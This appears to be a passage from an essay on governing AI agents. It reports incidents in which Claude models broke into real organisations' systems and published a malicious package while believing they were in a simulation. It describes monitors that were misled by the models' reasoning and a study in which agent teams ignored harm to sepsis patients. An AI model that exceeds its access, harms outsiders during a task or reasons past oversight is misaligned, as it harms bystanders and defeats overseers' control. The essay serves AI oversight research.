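| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so more evidence of that made no difference. It responded to evidence about permission but almost never looked for any.

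Mythos 5 did worse. Evidence that the internet was real, shown just before the model committed to publishing the package, raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility in its written reasoning from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of the evidence.

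A reminder to stay within scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This is a problem for blocks 4 and 7, which rely on limits that people set in advance. However, the replays began when the model was already pursuing a harmful plan, and a clear limit at the start might have kept it from forming that plan.

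In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, compared with roughly 30% for the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% is hard to interpret.

### When does use begin?

The framework would place these exercises in its first column, as preparation. Tests of physical machines can also hurt outsiders, as when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. But everyone involved knew that the car was on a public road, whereas Anthropic believed its exercises were sealed off.

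The line between "before" and "during" use should therefore be drawn when a system can first affect somebody who has not agreed to take part in the test, rather than at release. On this definition, the Mythos 5 exercise became use about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900, when the model first reached the internet. A developer may not notice that moment, so it would have to supervise a test as if it were use whenever one mistake could give the system internet access.

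Keeping tests offline would not be enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Developers also use models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October report on unintended actions during both internal use and evaluations.

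The framework needs two timelines for general-purpose agents, one for the model and one for each run. The model goes through training, testing, internal use and release. A run begins when someone gives an agent a task and access to tools, and ends when that access ends. Each run has its own before, during and after, even while the model is still in testing.

The third phase is also harder to carry out for a general-purpose agent than for a drone. The Opus 4.6 run took place in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the run. A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and marked 9.2 million for closer reading. Reading those at one minute each would take a person more than 75 years of full-time work, so Anthropic used Claude to read them.

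The fourth incident came to light because Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. This is slight evidence that people look harder when they expect to give an account. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff may give it confidential information. It is still an incomplete forum for block 3, since Anthropic chose it and agreed to the inquiry voluntarily.

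In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless, and said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. An operator who reports honestly in block 6 can mislead a forum in the same way.

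### Who deploys an agent?

Anthropic had trained the models and ran the tests, and Irregular had built the environment. The organisations the models broke into had no part in the arrangement. The tracing condition would have required somebody who understood both what the models might do and what they could reach, and apparently nobody did.

Ordinary use involves more parties. The EU AI Act separates a system's provider from its deployer, but the person who types the instructions may be a third party, and the agent may deal with agents that belong to others. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) points out that web use can cross jurisdictions and that nobody can centrally control all the agents on the web. In its example, a patient registered with a clinic in one country asks for a vaccination in another. Agents may act for the patient and for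 medical staff, each country has its own health policies, and eligibility rules can change frequently. Block 1 then contains two institutions, neither with authority over the whole transaction.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) avoids this difficulty by assuming that a single company runs the agent. Its pillars are transparency, accountability and trustworthiness. For transparency, the company records each agent's goals, permissions, actions and changes of state from start to finish. For accountability, it keeps a journal that links decisions to the people and agents that made them. Trustworthiness consists mostly of rules about when a person must approve an action. An agent starts as an assistant that only recommends, and gains independence in four stages as it proves reliable.

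The proposal divides up time better than the nine blocks do, because its phases belong to each run of an agent. It also includes a safeguard that might have prevented the worst incident, since a fixed rule that a person must approve anything an agent publishes would have stopped the malicious package if it covered tests. The proposal also lets a language model judge ambiguous cases, which would have been riskier because a model could accept the argument that the surroundings were simulated.

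The three pillars don't include an outside body that the company must answer to, so they correspond mainly to the lower two rows of the grid. Nobody has evaluated the pillars. Cheng and colleagues illustrate them with an agent that answers customers' emails, but state that the example is neither a production deployment nor an empirical evaluation.

### Can software read what a model is thinking?

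Block 8 requires a mechanism that checks a system's output against its goals. For a drone, that can mean comparing its position with a destination. The break-ins would have passed the same check because the models were pursuing the goal they had received, so the mechanism needed to check the means they used.

Monitoring the model's actions and written reasoning is one way to check the means it uses. Anthropic tested several monitors on the recorded incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

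A newer method produces written descriptions of a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers in which it represents information. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second turns the description back into numbers. Training rewards the pair when those numbers are close to the original activation, so the description has to carry information about what the activation contains. In an audit of Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

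The weakness is that training rewards descriptions that help R reconstruct the numbers accurately, and these can contain invented details. In the Mythos 5 incident, the method gave only weak evidence that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state.

Anthropic nevertheless said in December 2026 that it runs monitors based on such tools in production. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits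 of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective.

For now, a simple limit on what an agent can access is probably the strongest part of the technical layer, because it works regardless of the model's reasoning. It failed in this case because nobody had checked that it was in place.

### Who is responsible in a team of agents?

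When one agent hands out work to others, much of the supervision takes place between machines, although the socio-technical layer was supposed to contain people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects safety. The standard team had one manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model. The manager divided a job into eight parts and gave one to each programmer, and the programmers could not message each other.

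In one job, the team had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27. Even with no false alarms, the average would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between them.

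With some models, teams of agents caught far fewer cases than a single agent. The share of cases caught fell by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but by only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The second job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing the model alone, or even by testing a team on a different job.

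Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists know from bystanders who each leave an emergency to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software. When they did find that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. The researchers tried several remedies, usually running each arrangement about 30 times per model:

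| Arrangement in the sepsis job | Cases caught, compared with the standard team | Share of the gain explained by testing, finding and fixing faults |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 points | 84% |
| Group chat | +12.5 points, not statistically significant | 74% |
| One programmer named as safety lead | +26.4 points | 76% |
| Safety document written by the manager | +15.2 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and safety document | +31.8 points | 62% |

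The safety lead was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. The document seems to have worked by making each programmer more cautious. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Only the lead and the document together consistently brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. In the news job, Opus 4.6 teams with both were still about 8 points below that level.

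The percentages in the last column are less certain than the gains. The researchers assigned the arrangements but not the behaviours, so a cautious team might have tested more and also caught more cases for other reasons. In the news job, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models came from Anthropic, and another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour.

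Naming a lead settles the division of labour, but an agent, like the drone, can't be held to account, so a person still has to answer for the team. Nobody had told the agents whether catching sepsis or saving money came first, a decision that belongs to people. The drone's programmers had likewise left its two prohibitions unranked. The manager agent was filling in for block 1 when it wrote the safety document.

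### Evaluators inside the labs

Before the exercises, someone outside the company could have asked whether the tests were properly sealed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law that might make such outside checks routine. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the government could block training as well as releases, and a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

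The power over training is the important change. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, called for the government to be able to block the deployment of dangerous models. A regulator with that power alone would have been too late to prevent any of the four incidents. Under the waiting period, regulators would also treat internal use as a phase with its own risks.

Embedded evaluators come closer to filling block 2 than anything in the Dutch armed forces. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and they would check, among other things, how well people and software oversee its agents. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to work with such evaluators. They can report what they see, but they would need the legal power that Amodei proposes to stop a project against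 the company's will. Unlike a battery that is shooting down missiles, a training run usually has a safe state, because a developer can pause it.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulates, since large labs could absorb fixed costs that start-ups could not. He also says the plan does not suit the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported his view that safety is the developers' own job and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

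A law could address the objection about start-ups by exempting developers whose models are well behind the most capable ones. But that would leave smaller models unsupervised, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Sacks is right that evaluators in a few labs would do little about downloadable models, but leaving safety to developers would be no more effective.

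Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei's earlier essay that competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The November proposal partly answers this criticism by asking for a law, but Anthropic decides whom to let in until Congress passes one.

### What becomes of the nine blocks?

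| Block | Result | Who has to do what |
|---|---|---|
| 1, supervision | Splits | Government decides what a developer may train and release. The deployer decides which systems and accounts an agent may reach. |
| 2, oversight | Survives where a company hosts the model | Outside evaluators can monitor the developer, but not copies on other people's computers. |
| 3, review | Survives | The forum must be able to question developers as well as deployers, and hear outsiders whom an agent has harmed. |
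| 4, control in advance | Splits | The developer knows how the model tends to behave, the deployer knows what it can reach, and the user knows what the task is for. |
| 5, ongoing control | Loses its meaning for long or numerous runs | Software watches the agents and people watch the software. A user can still approve the actions of one slow agent. |
| 6, accountability | Splits | The developer explains the model's behaviour, the deployer its access and the user the instructions. |
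| 7, input | Splits | The developer trains the model to respect limits, the deployer enforces them and the user states the scope of the task. |
| 8, feedback | Loses its meaning as written | Developers and deployers have to check the means an agent uses as well as its progress towards the goal. |
| 9, output | Survives | Developers and deployers keep records. Developers can also replay a run with different facts. |

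Block 5 fails for agents mainly because there are too many of them for people to supervise. One person can supervise perhaps ten systems that request help a few times an hour, but a company may have thousands of agents that never request it.

The four split blocks create a new risk, because a developer, a deployer and a user can each assume that another of them has set the limits. *Aligning AI Teams* suggests that one remedy is to put one party in charge of the whole, with authority to change any part, although its experiments involved machines. For an agent, that party could be a named person at the deployer who approves each grant of access and can withdraw it. A private user who runs an agent at home has nobody to fill that role.

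Models that anyone can download are the hardest case. After release, the developer cannot monitor, correct or recall them, and may not know who is using them. They resemble an autonomous weapon under the Dutch definition, which nobody can stop once its attack has begun, but the developer of a downloadable model has not chosen a target, area or time limit.
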